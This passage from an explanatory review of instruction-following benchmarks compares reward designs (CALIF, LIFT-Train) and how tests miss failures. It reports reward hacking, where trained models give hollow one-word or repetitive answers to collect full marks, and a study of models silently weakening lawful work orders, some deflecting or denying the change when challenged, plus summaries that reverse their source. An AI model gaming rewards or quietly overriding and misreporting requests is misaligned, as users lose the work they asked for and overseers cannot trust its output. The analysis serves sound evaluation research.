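where π is that earlier model, yₜ is the response's t-th token and |y| is the number of tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B, training on constraint rewards lowered the average ℓ from −1.50 to −5.91. A typical token went from a probability of about 22% to about 0.3%, so the earlier model would have found the new responses very strange replies to the requests.

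Bayes' rule gives a sum of log-probabilities over tokens, but the sum penalises length, and responses were already getting too short. Averaging removes that penalty. However, a likely response isn't necessarily a good one. The 118-tyre response would have a very high average, because after a few dozen repetitions of "tyre", the most likely next word is "tyre". The derivation explains why a constraint-only reward is incomplete, but it doesn't guarantee that adding likelihood will fix it.

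### Rewarding a likelihood that is neither too low nor too high

Yoon and colleagues' remedy, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), sets two limits for each training prompt. Before training starts, the model writes one response to the full prompt and another to the request alone. The average log-probability of each, given only the request, provides a lower limit ℓ₀ and an upper limit ℓ₁. Suppose these are −1.6 and −1.1 for the puncture prompt. Three invented responses that pass every check would then earn different rewards:

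| Response | ℓ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 120 unrelated words, two of them "valve" | −7.0 | 1.0 |
| clear advice in 130 words | −1.3 | 1.1 |
| "tyre" 118 times and "valve" twice | −0.2 | 0 |

A response below the lower limit keeps its ordinary reward. A response between the limits gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. A response above the upper limit gets nothing.

Even a small bonus can affect training, although the unrelated words still earn 1.0. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with others to the same prompt and rescales the differences. When all of them pass, the bonus alone determines which ones the model learns from. That may be why bonuses as small as 0.001 also preserved quality.

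The results for Qwen3-1.7B show what each part contributes:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average ℓ | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Constraints plus likelihood, no limits | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
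| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Directly rewarding likelihood replaced very short answers with long, repetitive ones. In the long answers, 18% of adjacent token pairs were distinct, compared with 71% before training. Removing the lower limit brought the short answers back, because the bonus no longer distinguished them from good answers.

RLVR usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, making this penalty strong enough to restore the original quality left constraint satisfaction at 23.00, less than a point above where it started.

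Averaged over all five models, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64 and left quality at 4.59, slightly above its starting value. The constraint gain was less than half that from the ordinary reward. A leaderboard that reports only constraint scores would put the models trained with the ordinary reward ten points ahead, even though GPT-5.6 Sol preferred the CALIF-trained models' answers in most direct comparisons.

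CALIF does better than the ordinary reward on tests with broader criteria. It raised the task-level pass rate of all five models on the part of AdvancedIF with single complex requests. The ordinary reward lowered Qwen3-1.7B's rate from 18.1% to 12.4% but raised the rate of Qwen3-4B with reasoning from 41.1% to 44.6%, so training on constraints isn't always harmful. Across AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, CALIF improved on the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the ordinary reward did so in 14.

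CALIF relies on the original model already answering the request well, because that model sets both limits. This also makes CALIF better suited to training than to testing, since a test that used one model's likelihoods to grade another would penalise good answers in an unfamiliar style.

### Scoring content together with format

Another way to keep the answer is to make part of it a constraint. LIFT-Train, the training counterpart of LIFT-Bench, contains 34,258 document-writing tasks. Its reward covers what each section should discuss as well as keywords, letter case and language. *LIFT* compares it with IFTrain by training Qwen2.5-7B on each for 180 steps:

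| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.723 |
| IFBench | 0.270 | 0.430 | 0.278 |
| LIFT-Bench | 0.423 | 0.451 | 0.822 |
| AdvancedIF | 0.392 | 0.374 | 0.401 |
| ComplexBench, English | 0.324 | 0.316 | 0.327 |

Each training set mainly raised scores on the tests that resemble it. LIFT-Train's gains on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are under one point and could be noise, so they are weak evidence that it makes models better at following instructions in general.

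Response lengths are much stronger evidence. During training on IFTrain, the median response to a fixed set of 200 validation prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5, and then to 18 after 390 steps. By then, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and a reward of at least 0.8. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The model answered "China" and received the maximum reward. During training on LIFT-Train, the median stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no response had both fewer than 30 words and a reward of at least 0.8.

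Yoon and colleagues saw the same collapse with different models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But both teams used IFTrain's constraints, and another set might be harder to satisfy with a single word.

LIFT-Train may have avoided the collapse because its reward scores content, but the two training sets also differ in other ways. LIFT-Train asks for documents, often with an outline in which every section needs at least a paragraph, while some of IFTrain's prompts are questions with short answers. IFTrain's reward is also almost all or nothing, whereas LIFT-Train's gives partial credit. To reduce the difference in format, *LIFT* also tested training on a version without outlines, and response lengths still did not collapse. However, the prompts in that version still asked for documents, and their topics still differed from IFTrain's. A cleaner experiment would keep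 LIFT-Train's prompts and remove only the content criteria from the reward.

LIFT-Train also seems to protect less against hollow answers than *LIFT* suggests. *LIFT* says that a response that met every formatting constraint without a meaningful document would score close to zero. But roughly half of the constraints are verifiable, so a hollow response that met all of those could earn about half the marks. That is still much less than the full marks that IFTrain gave "China", and the model could still raise its score substantially by writing the content.

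DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model that answered with five numbers, does well when a test scores content. It averages 0.94 on LIFT-Bench's sectioned tasks and 0.81 on its whole-response tasks, where only Kimi K3 scores higher among the 17 models. It can evidently write something useful while satisfying constraints, at least when the prompt states what the text should cover.

### Leaked prompts, familiar constraints and familiar generators

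A high score may also reflect practice on the test rather than a general ability. How to check for this depends on what the model practised:

| In training, the model saw | Do new prompts from the same pipeline help? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| the test's own prompts | yes | keeping some prompts private |
| other prompts with the same constraint types | no | new constraint types |
| other prompts from the same generator | no | prompts from an unrelated source |

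Leaked prompts are the easiest problem to solve, because a synthetic pipeline can easily replace them. They may also matter less than people fear. GPT-5 did almost as well on the altered prompts in IFEval++ as on IFEval's originals, so memorised prompts explain little of its score.

Familiar constraint types are a bigger concern. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded from the gap between models' scores on IFEval and IFBench that most models overfit strongly to IFEval's constraint types. Their experiment with parameter ranges supports this, since a model trained only on long limits did worse on short ones. New requests alone wouldn't have exposed either weakness.

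IFBench's constraints may also just be harder, but the training results help a little to separate the two explanations. Training on IFTrain raised Qwen2.5-7B's IFBench score by 16 points, although most of IFTrain's constraint types differ from IFBench's. Lack of practice with unusual constraints therefore explains part of the gap. How much is unclear, because some of the gain may come from shorter answers. A one-word response satisfies any limit on repeating words, even if the model has never seen that limit.

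Developers can train on any published constraint type, so a builder who wants to measure generalisation to new types should keep some types and their verifiers out of every public release.

LIFT-Bench shows why it is harder to keep a model from learning the habits of a prompt generator than to keep test prompts out of its training data. The benchmark uses one pipeline to generate its training and test tasks, but assigns each topic to only one of the two sets. Every test prompt was new to the model, yet training still raised its score by 40 points while barely changing its scores on the other tests. The model may have learned the layout of the prompts, the kinds of content they ask for, or what the judge accepts, since the same judge provides both the reward and the test score. More test prompts from the same pipeline would have the same problem.

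The same could happen by accident if a developer uses a published pipeline to produce training data. A builder can check for this by comparing the model's rank on the synthetic test with its rank on a small set of human-written prompts, as in the previous section. A model that ranks far higher on the synthetic test was probably trained on similar data.

### When a model changes the instruction

A response can also look complete without being what the user asked for. Suppose a business asks for payment terms with a 5% late fee, in under 80 words, using the word "invoice" twice. The model writes 70 clear words with "invoice" twice, which passes all the format checks, but it replaces the 5% fee with "a reasonable charge may apply".

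*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) measured how often models silently override an instruction, meaning that they weaken or alter it without flagging the change. The study gave 15 models 145 lawful and clear work orders from 12 business areas, such as drafting negotiated payment terms, writing a staff policy or updating an internal programming interface. Models could suggest changes as long as they kept them separate from the draft.

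Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 42.8% of the prompts and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%. Gemini 4 Neon followed with 13.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol with 12.4%, and the other 11 models averaged about 4.5%. (These rates count missing responses as free of overrides. Without the missing ones, the two Claude models' rates are 46.3% and 35.8%.) The difference was largest in four areas:

| Business area | The two Claude models | The other 13 models |
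|---|---|---|
| Legal | 70.8% | 19.9% |
| Human resources | 66.7% | 5.1% |
| Healthcare operations | 65.4% | 5.9% |
| Financial and wealth management | 65.4% | 6.5% |

With about 12 prompts per area, each Claude figure is based on roughly 25 responses, so the order of the four areas means little. The overall gap between the Claude models and the rest is far too large to be due to chance.

Judging the drafts is a larger source of uncertainty than sampling error. Someone has to decide whether a draft weakens an instruction or just words it carefully, and a stricter or looser standard could change the rates considerably. AlShikh is also a co-founder of Writer, which sells its own language models to businesses and so competes with the developers of the models in the study. That is a reason to replicate the study, ideally with the prompts, responses and verdicts published for others to check.

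AlShikh also challenged Claude over four turns about 65 of the overrides. In 75.4% of these cases Claude admitted substituting its own judgment, though an admission only helps a user who has already noticed the change. In 20.0% it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) documents similar behaviour in summaries. In some of its examples, GPT-4o silently reversed a claim in the document, although the system prompt told it to report what the document said and not to correct it. The documents included false claims, such as that the MMR vaccine has been proven to cause autism. It is understandable that a model would not repeat these, but a summary that states the opposite misleads someone who needs to know what the document claims. A note alongside an accurate summary would have dealt with the falsehood.

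Format checks miss failures in which the model changes the request but still meets the format constraints. A general quality rating might miss them too. Judges reward text that seems helpful and accurate, so a softened contract clause or a summary that corrects its source could score higher than the version the user requested, particularly if the judge favors the same changes.

### Scoring the request alongside the constraints

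A test builder can cover both hollow answers and silent changes by adding a few yes/no criteria for the request itself. For the puncture prompt, they might be:

- Does it explain how to find the hole?
- Does it explain how to patch the tube or replace it?
- Does it explain how to refit the tyre?

If a request contains specific terms, each one should have its own criterion. For example, if the request is for a payment clause with a 5% late fee, a response that omits the fee would probably pass "Is this a good payment clause?" but would fail "Does it set a late fee of 5%?" A program can find the figure, but a judge should confirm that the clause imposes the fee, since "We no longer charge 5%" contains the same number.

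The judge should be given the constraints, so that it doesn't mark an answer down for being short or avoiding commas, but it should decide only whether the response meets the criterion. Running each model on the request without the constraint shows whether the constraint caused a failure. If the model explains how to refit the tyre only in its unconstrained answer, it was able to help but left the information out of the constrained one. If it fails both times, the request may be too hard for it.

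Two program checks that take little compute can select responses for a person to read. One flags a response that is much shorter than the model's answer to the same request without constraints, unless the constraints require that. The other flags a response with few distinct word pairs. These checks would have flagged "config" and the 118 tyres, but not the softened payment terms.

The builder should then report three results: the share of responses that meet every constraint, the share that carry out the request, and the share that do both. The first two don't determine the third. If a model meets every constraint on 70% of prompts and carries out the request on 70%, it could be doing both on anywhere from 40% to 70%.
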